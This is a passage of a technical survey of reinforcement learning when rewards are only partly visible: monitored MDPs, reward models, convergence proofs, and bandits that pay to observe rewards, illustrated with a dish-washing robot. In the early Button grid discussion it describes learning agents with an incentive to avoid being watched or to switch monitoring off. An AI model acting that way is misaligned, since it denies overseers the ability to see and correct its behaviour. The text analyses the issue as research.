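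In the *sequential* version, the agent first picks the environment action with the highest Qᵉ, then the monitor action with the highest Qᵐ given that choice. The update to Qᵐ also assumes that Qᵉ will determine the next environment action, so both tables now assume the same future environment actions. This version also finds the best policy in the Simple and Penalty grids. In the Button grid, it reaches the goal safely but never turns monitoring off. Pressing the button takes a move that brings the agent no closer to the goal, so it never has the highest Qᵉ, and the agent doesn't use Qᵐ to choose environment actions.

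Parisi and colleagues prove that the sequential version learns an optimal policy under their three conditions if the Mon-MDP is also invariant, meaning that some optimal policy is also optimal for the environment alone. The Button grid isn't invariant. The proof assumes that ties break the right way. Suppose two routes to the goal are equally short, but only one passes a switch that turns monitoring off. Both have the same value in Qᵉ, so the agent may take the one without the switch, even though the task is invariant.

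### Learning a model of the reward

The fifth method goes back to a single Q table and fills the gap with a *reward model*. In these grids the model is a second table, R(sᵉ, aᵉ), which holds the average of all the rewards the agent has seen for each environment state and action. When it sees another reward r̂, it adds one to the count N(sᵉ, aᵉ) and revises the average:

R(sᵉ, aᵉ) ← [ (N(sᵉ, aᵉ) − 1) R(sᵉ, aᵉ) + r̂ ] / N(sᵉ, aᵉ)

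When the agent receives ⊥, it leaves both unchanged. In either case, it then uses R(sᵉ, aᵉ) as x in the Q-learning update, even if it has just seen the actual reward.

Suppose the robot has scrubbed three pans under the light and received grades of 1, 1 and −1, so the average, R, is 1/3. A fourth visible grade of 1 raises R to 0.5. The robot then scrubs a fifth pan in the dark. It can't see the grade, so R stays at 0.5, but it can still update the value of scrubbing, using 0.5 as the reward along with the next state and the monitor reward it received.

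With this method the agent found the best policy in all three grids. It no longer has an incentive to avoid being watched, because R does not include the monitor's state or action. A move with a request and the same move without one have the same x and differ only by the 0.2. Once the agent has seen a penalty of 10, it also counts that penalty when it estimates the value of stepping on that cell unwatched. It has no reason to ask at the goal, since an unwatched goal is worth the full point. In the Button grid, the single Q table combines both kinds of reward over the same future, so the agent can learn that the saving from pressing the button outweighs the extra move.

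An agent that has never seen the reward for a move can rely only on the initial entry in R. If that entry is 0, the agent makes the same mistake about the move as an agent that counts ⊥ as zero, until it tries the move while being watched.

The method also depends on a truthful monitor. If the monitor clips rewards, R will contain −1 for the move from B to A, and the agent will again have no preference between the two round trips. Wrong rewards from only some sources can also make R wrong. Suppose the owner grades dishes correctly, but a child in the house gives 1 for everything. If rinsing a pan is worth −1 and half the visible grades come from the child, R will be 0 for that action. R leaves out the monitor's state, which lets the robot apply what it sees in one situation to all the others but also prevents it from separating the child's grades from the owner's.

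### Why the reward model leads to an optimal policy

Parisi and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy if the states and actions are finite and the three conditions hold: the agent can get from any joint state to any other, it can see each environment reward in at least some circumstances, and the monitor is truthful. The proof also places two requirements on how the agent learns.

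*Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) calls a policy *greedy in the limit with infinite exploration* if it tries every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and in the limit always takes the action with the highest estimated value. ε-greedy exploration can meet both conditions if ε goes to zero slowly enough.

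The other concerns the learning rate. The *Robbins–Monro conditions* require that the learning rates for each state and action add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n at the nth visit meets both conditions. The sum of the rates, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so the agent can correct any initial value, however wrong. The sum of their squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, stays below 1.65, so the effect of random fluctuations dies out.

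The proof then has four steps.

1. The agent visits every joint state and tries every joint action infinitely often. Some of these combinations reveal the environment reward, so it sees the reward for every environment state and action infinitely often. Because the monitor is truthful, what it sees is always the real reward.

2. Each entry in R is an average over an ever-growing number of rewards, so it converges to the true mean. (Parisi and colleagues cite the central limit theorem here, but the result they need is the law of large numbers.)

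3. The values that the agent is trying to estimate converge to the true ones. If no entry in R is off by more than δ, the value of any policy calculated from R is off by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which is δ/(1 − γ). This goes to zero along with δ.

4. Ordinary Q-learning finds the optimal values. The standard theorem, as stated in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), guarantees this with probability 1 for a finite discounted MDP with bounded rewards, given the infinite visits of step 1 and the Robbins–Monro conditions. Since the agent eventually acts greedily on these values, its behaviour becomes optimal.

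The last step needs care because the theorem assumes a fixed reward function and R keeps changing. Parisi and colleagues say only that the two updates are equivalent in the limit. The following argument fills the gap. For any small δ, there is a step after which every entry in R stays within δ of its true mean. Suppose two other learners start from the agent's Q table at that step and update it from the same moves, one using the true mean rewards plus δ and the other using the true mean rewards minus δ. Raising a reward or a value in the Q-learning formula never lowers the result, so the agent's values always lie between those of the two learners. Both learners have fixed rewards, so the theorem applies and their values converge to the optimal ones plus and minus δ/(1 − γ). Since δ can be as small as we like, the agent's values converge to the optimal ones.

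The second step has a more serious gap. The average of the rewards the agent sees matches the average of all rewards only if the chance of seeing a reward doesn't depend on its value. Suppose scrubbing gets a pan clean nine times out of ten, for a mean reward of 0.8, and the owner gives a grade only when a pan comes out dirty. The monitor is truthful because the owner never gives a false grade. If every treatment fails now and then, the robot sees a grade for each one infinitely often. All three conditions hold, but every grade the robot sees for scrubbing is −1, so R converges to −1 instead of 0.8.

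The definition of a Mon-MDP allows this, because the monitor function takes rᵉ as an input. One of the monitors in Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling similarly hides half of all positive and negative rewards but no zeros. If an action earned 1 or 0 with equal probability, the visible rewards would average 1/3 instead of 1/2. The proof needs a further condition to be correct in general, either that a given action in a given state always earns the same reward or that the chance of seeing a reward doesn't depend on its size. The three grids meet this condition because only the monitor's state and action determine whether the agent sees a reward.

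### How much slower learning becomes

The proof shows that the agent converges but not how long it takes. To measure the delay, Parisi and colleagues compared the reward model with an *oracle*, a Q-learning agent that always sees the environment reward. The oracle still takes monitor actions and receives monitor rewards, so it has to learn not to ask. Like the reward model, it averages rewards in a table. The two differ only in how often they see the environment reward.

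The comparison used the three grids and three harder monitors. In the *five-monitor* version, one of five monitors, chosen at random, is on at each step. If the agent asks that monitor, it receives a penalty of 0.2 and sees the reward. If it asks any of the others, it receives ⊥ and a bonus of 0.001. In the *limited-time* version, monitoring can switch off at any step for the rest of the episode. The *battery* version gives an extra point for reaching the goal with an empty battery.

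Each task had a version with fixed rewards and one in which the environment reward varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05. Training lasted 10,000 steps with fixed rewards and 100,000 with noise, and there were 100 runs of each. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent settled on an optimal policy, counting only the runs in which it did.

| Task | Oracle, fixed rewards | Reward model, fixed rewards | Oracle, noisy rewards | Reward model, noisy rewards |
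|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97 | 160 | 6,703 | 10,790 |
| Penalty | 353 | 445 | 5,686 | 9,793 |
| Button | 612 | 662 | 5,640 | 11,312 |
| Five monitors | 1,568 | 2,146 | 23,087 | 56,346 |
| Limited time | 1,911 | 2,109 | 26,977 | 58,790 |
| Battery | 2,157 | 2,252 | 20,197 | 47,342 |

The oracle succeeded in every run. The reward model succeeded in at least 97 runs out of 100 on every task.

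With fixed rewards, the agent needs to see each reward only once, and the delay is mostly small. It is 4% in the battery task and 8% in the Button grid, but 65% in the Simple grid, where there is little else to learn. With noise, the agent must see each reward many times before its average is accurate, and it needs 1.6 to 2.4 times as many steps as the oracle. Parisi and colleagues write that the gap is larger for the harder monitors, but in relative terms this is true only with noise.

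Noise matters so much partly because small errors add up. An error of δ in every entry of R can shift a policy's value by as much as δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ in these experiments. If a reward has a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of 100 observations has a typical error of 0.005, which in the worst case could shift a value by 0.5. The actual errors partly cancel out, but the agent may have to choose between policies whose values differ by much less than 0.5.

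The methods with two tables also ran on the harder monitors, with fixed rewards. With five monitors, the sequential version succeeded in every run and needed only 1,639 steps, fewer than the reward model. It never succeeded in the battery task, because it goes straight to the goal instead of waiting for the battery to run down. The joint version succeeded in 99 runs of the battery task but in none with five monitors, because the bonus of 0.001 misleads it. Collected for ever, the bonus is worth 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1. When the agent is one move from the goal, the values in its two tables sum to about 1 + 0.001 = 1.001 for entering the goal and about 0.99 + 0.1 = 1.09 for walking into a wall, so it never enters the goal. With limited time, both versions succeeded in about 72% of runs.

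With noisy rewards, neither of them ever succeeded in any task. This is limited evidence about the two tables, because all the methods used a learning rate of 1. Each update therefore replaced the old value completely, and Qᵉ contained the noise of whichever reward the agent had seen last. The reward model averages its rewards before using them, and a smaller learning rate would have averaged them in Qᵉ too.

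That learning rate also breaks the Robbins–Monro conditions, and exploration stopped at the end of training, so the experiments don't test the proof directly. They do show how much the agent's exploration matters. With limited time, the agent can see its rewards for about five steps on average at the start of an episode, and under ε-greedy exploration it spends those steps on random actions, including ones whose rewards it already knows. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the agent should use those steps to try actions whose rewards it has not yet seen.

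## The price of looking in one-step choices

In the nine-cell grids, the agent asked to see its rewards partly at random, without weighing the penalty for asking against what it might learn. That tradeoff is easiest to study in a task without states, where each choice affects only the current reward. Suppose the dark kitchen has only one kind of dish, and the robot has K ways to wash it. For simplicity, a clean dish now earns 1 point and a dirty one earns 0.

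Such a task is a *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, and each option is an *arm*. Every arm pays random rewards with a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. Krueger and colleagues add a query cost c, the same for every arm and every round, and tell the agent the number of rounds, n, in advance. Let μ* be the average of the best arm, Rₜ the reward in round t, and Qₜ a number that is 1 if the agent looks in that round and 0 if it doesn't. The *regret* is the expected value of

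(μ* − R₁ + cQ₁) + (μ* − R₂ + cQ₂) + … + (μ* − Rₙ + cQₙ)

This is what the robot loses compared with one that knows the best treatment and always works in the dark.

If c = 0, the agent can look every time, and the task is an ordinary bandit. Now suppose the average rewards of the best and worst arms differ by D. Choosing the wrong arm loses at most nD over the whole task, so if c is larger than nD, even one look loses more reward than it can gain. The agent should then pick whichever arm seemed best beforehand.

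Looks can also be worthwhile when c is much larger than the differences between arms. The agent should then use them purely to identify the best arm, because the reward it loses by trying poor arms is small compared with the query costs. Ordinary bandit algorithms do this badly, because they favour arms that already seem good and collect little evidence about the others. At moderate query costs, an algorithm has to balance identifying the best arm against limiting the reward it loses on poor ones.

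### Why the loss grows as n^(2/3)

The average of m grades typically misses the true average by about 1/√m, ignoring constant factors. To tell apart two arms whose averages differ by a *gap* Δ, the agent therefore needs about 1/Δ² looks, which add c/Δ² to its loss. If it picks an arm without looking, it loses up to nΔ. So its loss is roughly the smaller of nΔ and c/Δ².

A wider gap raises nΔ and lowers c/Δ², so the loss is largest when they are equal. Solving nΔ = c/Δ² gives Δ = (c/n)^(1/3) and a loss of c^(1/3) n^(2/3).

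In an ordinary bandit, the agent loses only Δ each time it tries the worse arm, so it loses about 1/Δ over 1/Δ² trials. The smaller of nΔ and 1/Δ is largest at Δ = 1/√n, where the loss is √n. The table compares the two problems for n = 1,000,000 and c = 1.

| Gap | Loss from guessing | Cost of enough looks | Loss with a query cost | Loss in an ordinary bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
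| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The worst case is 10,000 points with a query cost and 1,000 without. In an ordinary bandit, experiments become cheaper as the arms get closer together, whereas a look costs c however close they are. (If c is below about 1/√n, here 0.001, the query costs no longer dominate and the ordinary rate of √n returns.)

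Schulze and Evans describe a medical trial in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each patient, and two treatments have performed almost equally well after 200 patients. They ask whether the trial should continue. By the reasoning above, when the gap is small, choosing the worse treatment does little harm to each future patient, but finding the better one is expensive. The answer therefore depends on how many people will eventually receive the treatment.

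The calculation assumes the agent knows Δ, but it doesn't. In *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) prove that any algorithm's worst-case loss is at least a constant times c^(1/3) n^(2/3). Their proof uses K coins, one of which is biased by an amount proportional to (c/n)^(1/3). An agent that looks too rarely cannot find the biased coin, and one that looks often enough to find it incurs observation costs about as large as the loss it avoids. As written, the proof gives a positive bound only for more than six arms. In *The Price of Knowledge*, Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) cover two or more arms and show how the loss depends on the number of arms. With equal costs, it grows as (cK)^(1/3) n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, so having eight times as many arms only roughly doubles the loss.

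### Four classes of partial monitoring

These rates match two of the four classes in the theory of partial monitoring. Krueger and colleagues give the classification for problems with two possible outcomes.

| Class | Growth of worst-case regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One treatment is best whatever the grades turn out to be |
| Easy | √n | An ordinary bandit |
| Hard | n^(2/3) | A bandit with a query cost |
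| Hopeless | n | The lamp is broken and no action reveals a grade |

The bandit with a query cost is hard because its informative actions are never the best. Scrubbing and looking is always worse by c than scrubbing without looking. In an ordinary bandit, by contrast, the agent can learn about an arm by playing it, and that arm may be the best.

The classes describe how regret grows with n and ignore the size of c, although a robot's designer would care whether each look takes away 0.2 points or 50. They also describe the worst case, in which the gap shrinks as n grows. For a fixed gap, a good algorithm's regret grows only as fast as log n.

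Even then, observing rewards adds substantially to regret. Schur and colleagues prove that each inferior arm contributes regret at least proportional to (Δ + c)/Δ² times log n. The best arm contributes regret at least proportional to c/Δ² times log n, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and c = 1, the factor multiplying log n is 110 for the inferior arm and 100 for the best arm. In an ordinary bandit, the factor is 10 for the inferior arm and zero for the best arm, because playing the best arm adds no regret.

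### Look first, then stop for good

Krueger and colleagues argue that the best strategy is to look for a number of rounds and then never look again. If the robot doesn't look at one dish, it reaches the next with the same information and one fewer dish on which to use anything it learns. Looking is therefore worth no more than before, so a robot that was right to skip one look should skip all later ones. Once it stops looking, it should always use the treatment that seems best, since trying another without looking would teach it nothing.

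Schur and colleagues prove that for every strategy, including those that look at random or at set times, there is a look-then-stop strategy with no more regret, whatever the arms' averages. Their proof moves all the looks to the start. Suppose a robot with ten dishes looks at the first, fourth and eighth, and of the other seven scrubs five and rinses two. A second robot can look at the first three dishes instead, using the treatments the first robot would have used for its three looks. It can simulate what the first robot does between looks, because the dishes the first robot doesn't look at reveal nothing that could change its behaviour. The second robot then picks scrubbing with probability 5/7 or rinsing with probability 2/7, and uses that treatment for all seven remaining dishes. On average, both robots lose the same amount. The second could often do better by using the three grades to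 choose its treatment.

This result assumes, among other things, that each arm's average reward stays the same, because otherwise old grades go out of date. If the scouring pad wears out, for example, the robot should look again. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues, 2014) studies the extreme case, where an opponent may choose the rewards and the agent can pay c to see the reward of any arm, even one it didn't play. If the agent permanently stopped looking, the opponent could make the agent's chosen arm worthless without the agent noticing, so the agent has to spread its looks over the whole task.

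The worst-case loss still grows as (cK)^(1/3) n^(2/3), but it is now measured against the best single arm in hindsight. Seldin and colleagues prove that their bounds can be improved by at most logarithmic factors. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) gives an algorithm for the same problem with guarantees for both random and adversarial rewards, so the designer doesn't have to know in advance which kind the agent will face.

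The query cost must also stay the same over time, though it may differ between arms. If it is much lower once the owner is awake, the robot should wait until morning to look. The robot must also learn nothing about the reward in rounds when it doesn't look, which would not hold if the owner sometimes complained about dirty dishes without being asked.

The choice must also be the same in every round. If the robot sees whether it is holding a glass or a pan, it may skip looking at a glass, whose best treatment it knows, and then look at the next pan. Tucker and colleagues make this point about *contextual* bandits, in which the agent receives some information before each choice. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) extends the bound of Seldin and colleagues to contextual bandits. With d unrelated kinds of dish, the robot faces d separate bandits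 of about n/d rounds each. Adding up their losses gives d × (cK)^(1/3) (n/d)^(2/3), which is (cKd)^(1/3) n^(2/3). The argument fails altogether for a robot that must walk to a light switch, because its actions affect what it can do next, so it cannot rearrange the rounds freely.

Finally, the agent must know when the task ends. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, 2021) studies agents that don't. Such an agent can never stop looking permanently, because a longer future makes smaller gaps between arms worth finding, but its looks can become very rare. A number of looks proportional to log n is enough if one arm is best, but the agent needs more if two arms tie for best, because no amount of data can rule out a tiny difference between them. An ordinary bandit algorithm can ignore a tie, since it loses nothing by playing either arm. Merlis and colleagues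 also warn that if each look loses any fixed amount of reward, unnecessary looks make the regret grow in proportion to n. For example, a robot that checks every hundredth dish and loses 0.2 points per check will lose an average of 0.002 points per dish for ever.

### Why one more look can seem worthless

When the end is known and the rewards are fixed, the agent only has to decide which arms to look at and when to stop. In principle, it can solve both problems exactly by working backwards from the last round. If rewards are 0 or 1, all it knows about an arm is how many of each it has seen. With K arms and n rounds, there are up to about n^(2K) possible states of knowledge, or 10¹⁶ for two treatments and 10,000 dishes.

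One shortcut is to value only the next look. Suppose the robot has seen ten grades for each treatment, with six clean dishes from rinsing and four from scrubbing. One more grade can at most raise scrubbing to 5 out of 11 or lower rinsing to 6 out of 11, and rinsing still leads. The grade has no value by itself because it cannot change the robot's choice, so the robot stops looking.

This is a mistake if there are a million dishes left. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, there is still about a one in five chance that scrubbing is better. Settling on rinsing now loses about 0.02 points per dish on average, or 20,000 points in total. A hundred more looks could well reveal the error, and at c = 1 they would take 100 points off the robot's total. The robot has to estimate the value of a series of looks, because one more look alone can't change its choice.

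A more elaborate planner can make the same mistake. Schulze and Evans tested a tree search, which simulates possible futures, on two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, at a query cost of 0.5. With 30 rounds, the best strategy is to look in the first few, but the search almost never did. Its simulations continued with largely random play, which made no use of the rewards observed by looking. Schulze and Evans then changed the simulated agent to learn from the simulated rewards. In tasks of more than 15 rounds, this brought the search's return close to the best possible return minus the cost of three looks.

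Another shortcut is to compute a number for each arm, called an *index*, from that arm's record alone and pick the arm with the highest index. Krueger and colleagues point out that no index can be optimal with a query cost, because the choice between two arms can depend on a third.

Suppose the robot has 1,000 dishes to wash and each look deducts 80 points. Each treatment always gives the same reward, so one look reveals it. Rewards can be fractions, for dishes that are partly clean. Scrubbing is worth either 0 or 0.8 per dish, and soaking either 0.3 or 0.9, with each value equally likely. The table shows the expected total for each first move if the robot acts as well as possible afterwards, ignoring the point or so it may lose on the dishes it uses for looking.

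| Available treatments | No look | Look at scrubbing first | Look at soaking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing and soaking | 600 | 620 | 605 |
| Scrubbing, soaking and a third known to be worth 0.6 | 600 | 655 | 680 |

With two treatments, the robot should look at scrubbing first. If scrubbing turns out to be worthless, the robot can still soak the dishes without looking. Adding the third treatment gives it a safe option if soaking disappoints, so it should then look at soaking first. An index would rank scrubbing and soaking in the same order in both cases.

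### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that values several looks together. It estimates m, the number of looks in a row that would bring the second-best arm level with the best. It also estimates L, the expected loss over the remaining rounds if the agent settles on its current favourite. The agent looks only if

c × m < α × L

where α is a positive constant that the designer sets. If the inequality holds, a standard bandit algorithm chooses which arm to try. Otherwise the agent keeps its favourite for the rest of the task.

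For an arm with T looks and an estimated shortfall of Δ, they set m to 2((T + 1)Δ)², rounded up, with a minimum of 1, and use the rival with the smallest value. The formula squares (T + 1)Δ because overturning a lead requires the total of m grades to change by about (T + 1)Δ, and chance moves that total by only about √m.

In the rinsing and scrubbing example, the estimated success rates are 7/12 and 5/12 once the prior is included, so Δ is 1/6. With T = 10, m is 7. If c and α are both 1, the robot looks if it expects to lose more than 7 points by settling on rinsing. At an expected loss of 0.02 points per dish, it looks if more than about 350 dishes remain.

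They tested the rule over 10,000 rounds with rewards of 0 or 1 and query costs of 2 and 50. They compared it with three alternatives:

- a *knowledge gradient*, which estimates the value of several looks using bell-curve approximations;
- looking with probability 1/t in round t, which gives only about ten looks in the whole task;
- a bandit algorithm that stops looking once only one arm remains a candidate.

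The mind-changing rule never quite beat the others, but it was more reliable across the two costs. The last two alternatives ignore the cost and sometimes did badly. In a test with six arms and a cost of 2, the mind-changing rule did slightly better than stopping at a preset time, and its results depended less on the designer's choice of constant.

The rule has no proof, though, and it tended to stop looking too early in an independent test by Tucker and colleagues, which used two arms, a cost of 1, and tasks of 1,000 to 100,000 rounds. It settled on an arm sooner than their own methods did but was wrong much more often. This did little harm when the task was short or the gap between the arms was small, and more harm as either grew. In multi-step tasks, Schulze and Evans replaced m with a constant, and without tuning for each task, the agent looked far too often.

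### Stopping rules with guarantees

Tucker and colleagues turn the derivation of the n^(2/3) rate into a stopping rule. Their *Worth-it-Width* algorithm keeps a range of plausible averages for each arm. It stops when one arm is clearly best, or when no other arm could plausibly beat its choice by more than

w = (8c log(2Kn/δ)/n)^(1/3)

where δ is the chance of error that the designer accepts. This is the worst-case gap (c/n)^(1/3) with a safety margin. For two arms, a million rounds, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin raises the threshold from 0.01 to about 0.05. When Tucker and colleagues removed the second stopping condition, the algorithm did about as well for wide gaps but much worse for narrow ones, where it kept paying to settle a question of little importance.

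The *Fixed-N* method runs an ordinary bandit algorithm and stops looking after a preset number of rounds, N. If the underlying algorithm loses at most B√N in those rounds, where B is a constant, the total loss is at most about cN + nB/√N. The best choice is N = (nB/2c)^(2/3), which again gives the n^(2/3) rate. The method is simple and works with many algorithms, but it looks N times even when the best arm is obvious.

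A third method, *Delta Max Regret*, considers only the value of the next look but avoids the mistake in the rinsing example. It looks if one more grade would lower an upper bound on future regret by more than c. The bound depends on how uncertain the averages are, and each look reduces that uncertainty even if the favourite stays the same. The method also works with contexts. On records of which news articles visitors to Yahoo's front page clicked, it did as well as a model that was trained on all the data for free. Unlike the other two methods, it has no proven bound on its regret.

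When query costs differ between arms, the agent also has to decide where looking costs least. For example, Schur and colleagues note that a person can easily check a short factual answer from an AI, but checking a long mathematical derivation takes expert effort. If similar arms have similar rewards, the agent can estimate a high-cost arm's reward by querying similar low-cost arms, as their algorithm *C3-GP* does. In simulations where most of the uncertainty lay in low-cost arms, C3-GP's total loss hardly changed as the highest query cost rose, while the losses of Worth-it-Width and Fixed-N increased. Those two methods can't handle unequal costs, so Schur and colleagues had to run them as if every query had the highest cost.

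## Which rewards are worth paying to see in multi-step tasks

In a bandit, an agent can choose any arm in every round. In a multi-step task, it encounters some rewards whatever it does but needs many steps to reach others. So for each action in each state, it has to judge how much it would gain by knowing the reward for that action.

### The value of knowing one reward

Krueger and colleagues measure this gain by comparing two agents. The ignorant agent acts on its present beliefs. The informed agent has the same beliefs but also knows R(s, a), the average reward for action a in state s. The *value of information* is the expected difference between their returns:

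VOI = E[ V(π_inf) − V(π_ign) ]

Here π_inf and π_ign are the policies of the informed and ignorant agents, and V is the return of a policy over one episode. The average runs over all worlds the ignorant agent considers possible, weighted by their probability.

Suppose each rack in the dark kitchen holds nine glasses, which the robot can only rinse, and then one pan, which it can rinse or scrub. Rewards can now be any number. The robot's belief about the average reward for each treatment of the pan is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it expects 0 from the pan. If it knew the average for scrubbing, it would scrub when that average was above 0 and rinse otherwise. This would earn an average of 0.40 points per rack, which is the value of the information.

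The value of knowing several rewards can differ from the sum of their separate values. By the same calculation, knowing the average for rinsing is also worth 0.40, but knowing both averages is worth only 0.56, less than the sum of 0.80. Krueger and colleagues also try an "omniscient" version, which compares an agent that knows every reward with one that knows every reward except R(s, a). This version gives 0.17 for each treatment, and the sum of 0.34 is too low.

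The first version can also miss value altogether. For example, one way of cleaning a pan might earn a certain 1 point, while another has two steps, each worth 0 or 0.6 points with equal probability. If the robot learns that one step is worth 0.6, it still expects only 0.9 from the pair and keeps to the certain point. Learning about either step alone therefore seems worthless, although learning about both would reveal a better method a quarter of the time.

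Both versions assume *perfect information*, where the agent learns the average exactly. A look provides only *sample information*, one grade that may be unusually high or low. If single grades vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, one look at scrubbing is worth 0.28 points per rack and ten looks are worth 0.38. Over 4,096 racks, the first look adds about 1,155 points, the second adds 179, and the ninth adds just under 10. A robot that had to choose the number of looks in advance should therefore take eight at a query cost of 10, or 28 at a query cost of 1.

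### Rewards that no policy can avoid

The nine glasses contribute the same amount to both agents' returns, so their rewards cancel out of the formula. Observing those rewards therefore has no value, however uncertain the robot is about them. Krueger and colleagues compare this to the opening position in chess, which every game visits exactly once.

They test this in the *long-Y*, a corridor that splits at the far end into two final states. The agent should query only those two, because it passes through all the others under any policy. Schulze and Evans compare a similar task, *Late Fork*, with *Early Fork*, where the agent makes its only choice at the start and then follows one of two branches to the end. In Early Fork, every reward along a branch affects the value of choosing it, so the agent should query every state. The rewards that matter therefore depend on where the agent makes its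 choice. An agent that tried to learn the whole reward function would waste most of its queries in Late Fork.

A state is unavoidable in this sense only if every policy visits it equally often and, when later rewards count for less, equally early. If the robot could leave some glasses unwashed, the glasses' grades would matter. They would also matter if they were evidence about the pan's grade, for example because both depend on the same weak detergent.

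### Learning the layout before paying for rewards

A robot that doesn't query its reward still sees which state comes next. It can therefore learn where the corridor forks without querying, and then query only the rewards that could change its route. Krueger and colleagues note that in some tasks the best agent learns how the environment changes from state to state before it learns anything about rewards. Exploring without queries can still lose reward, since the robot may wash badly while it explores.

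*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this separation complete. The agent explores without rewards and receives a reward function only afterwards. According to the paper, learning rewards is not usually what makes reinforcement learning slow, because an agent that visits every important state often enough to learn the transitions could learn the rewards on the same visits. But if the agent had to pay to see the reward on each of those visits, the total cost could be very large.

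*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) shows that seeing far fewer rewards can be enough. The agent first explores without rewards. From the moves it recorded, it then repeatedly picks the one for which the predictions of the reward models that still fit the evidence differ most. A person says whether each chosen move was good or bad. The number of questions grows with the length of an episode and the complexity of the possible reward models. It does not grow with the complexity of the environment, and it grows only by logarithmic factors with the accuracy the designer wants.

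This works because each move is either good or bad, and the person's answers are right more than half the time by some fixed margin. Enough answers settle whether a move is good, so a more accurate policy needs no further questions about it. The result does not carry over directly to the dark kitchen, because it relies on a person who can judge moves from the record. A robot that can see only the grade of its current dish must get the right dish first.

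### When a look requires a journey

An agent can lose more by travelling to a reward than by observing it. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the value of information leaves out what the agent gives up on the way to a state that is hard to reach. In a Mon-MDP, the agent may also have to travel to whatever makes rewards visible. Kazemipour and colleagues tested monitors that reveal a reward in as few as 5% of attempts and deduct points for every attempt. At a 5% success rate and 0.2 points per attempt, the agent would lose an average of 4 points to see one reward.

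Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot can either ask its owner for a grade, losing 0.2 points per look, or walk to a lamp and turn it on. The robot misses 0.2 points' worth of washing during the walk and loses 0.02 points for each step the lamp is on. It loses nothing by turning the lamp off. For m looks in a row, the robot loses 0.2m points by asking and 0.2 + 0.02m points by using the lamp.

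| Looks in a row | Asking | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

Using the lamp carries a smaller total penalty than asking if the robot needs two or more looks close together. If it wants to see ten pans that arrive ten steps apart, the lamp has to stay on for 91 steps, and the total penalty is 2.02, slightly more than for asking. Making a separate walk for each pan would raise the penalty to 2.20. The robot should therefore save up the dishes it is unsure about and wash them in one batch under the light.

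The batch also changes which looks are worthwhile. Suppose five looks would each gain the robot 0.07 points, and that these gains add up. No single look justifies a request, which deducts 0.2 points, or a walk to the lamp. Together, the five looks gain 0.35 points, which exceeds the total deduction of 0.30 for making them under the lamp. A robot that valued each look separately would not walk to the lamp.

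Batching has no such advantage in the test worlds of Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, where each step with the monitor on carries the same penalty as a request. An agent that finishes an episode with the monitor on loses 2 points, twice the value of the large prize.

### Two rules for the number of looks

Krueger and colleagues build their agents on *posterior sampling*. Before each episode, the agent draws one possible world from its beliefs and follows the best policy for that world. All rewards in the sampled world are known, so posterior sampling never gives the agent a reason to query a reward, and the agent needs a separate rule for when to query. The simplest rule is to query the reward for each action in each state the first N times the agent takes that action there.

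In a *simulated query rollout*, the agent chooses N by sampling possible worlds, simulating the whole series of episodes in them for several values of N, and adopting the value with the best average result. A simplified version assumes that the simulated agent can pay to learn a state's reward without visiting the state. The agent can repeat the simulation before every episode, so that N suits the time remaining. But the same N applies everywhere, so the agent still pays to see rewards in states it cannot avoid.

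The alternative is to set a separate number for each state and action:

N(s, a) = k · E · VOI / c

E is the number of episodes left, c is the query cost, and k is a constant that sets how readily the agent queries. Multiplying both sides by c shows that the rule lets the agent spend up to k times as much on querying a reward as it would gain from knowing that reward perfectly.

With k = 1, the rule calls for too many looks. For the pan, with 4,096 racks to go, it starts at N = 1,634 for a query cost of 1, when only 28 looks are worthwhile, and at N = 163 for a query cost of 10, when only 8 are. N falls as the agent learns, since there is less left to find out. If the grades for scrubbing kept averaging 0, so that the two treatments still seemed equal, the agent would stop after about 135 looks at a query cost of 1 and about 30 at a query cost of 10.

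Krueger and colleagues compared these rules over 4,096 episodes, at query costs of 1 and 10, in three worlds whose layout the agent knew:

- a chain of length 10 with a reward only at the end;
- the long-Y, also of length 10;
- a 4 × 4 grid with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

The value-of-information rule did better in the long-Y, where it avoided looking in the corridor. The simplified rollouts did better in the chain and the grid, where the value-of-information agents earned more reward but had query costs that outweighed the gain. The authors suggest a smaller k. The value-of-information agents also looked too little in the early episodes because they estimated the value of information from a single sampled world, and in many sampled worlds, knowing a reward makes no difference even when it is well worth knowing.

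At the higher query cost, an agent that never looked at its rewards did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and to the agent's optimistic beliefs about rewards. The high query cost must have helped too. One of their baselines looks at the reward for each action in each state up to 25 times. In a chain of ten states with two actions each, that is up to 500 looks, or 5,000 points at a query cost of 10. If the end of the chain is worth 1 point, a perfect agent earns only 4,096 points in the whole experiment. Krueger and colleagues warn against treating these tests as a rigorous evaluation.

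### Planning over beliefs

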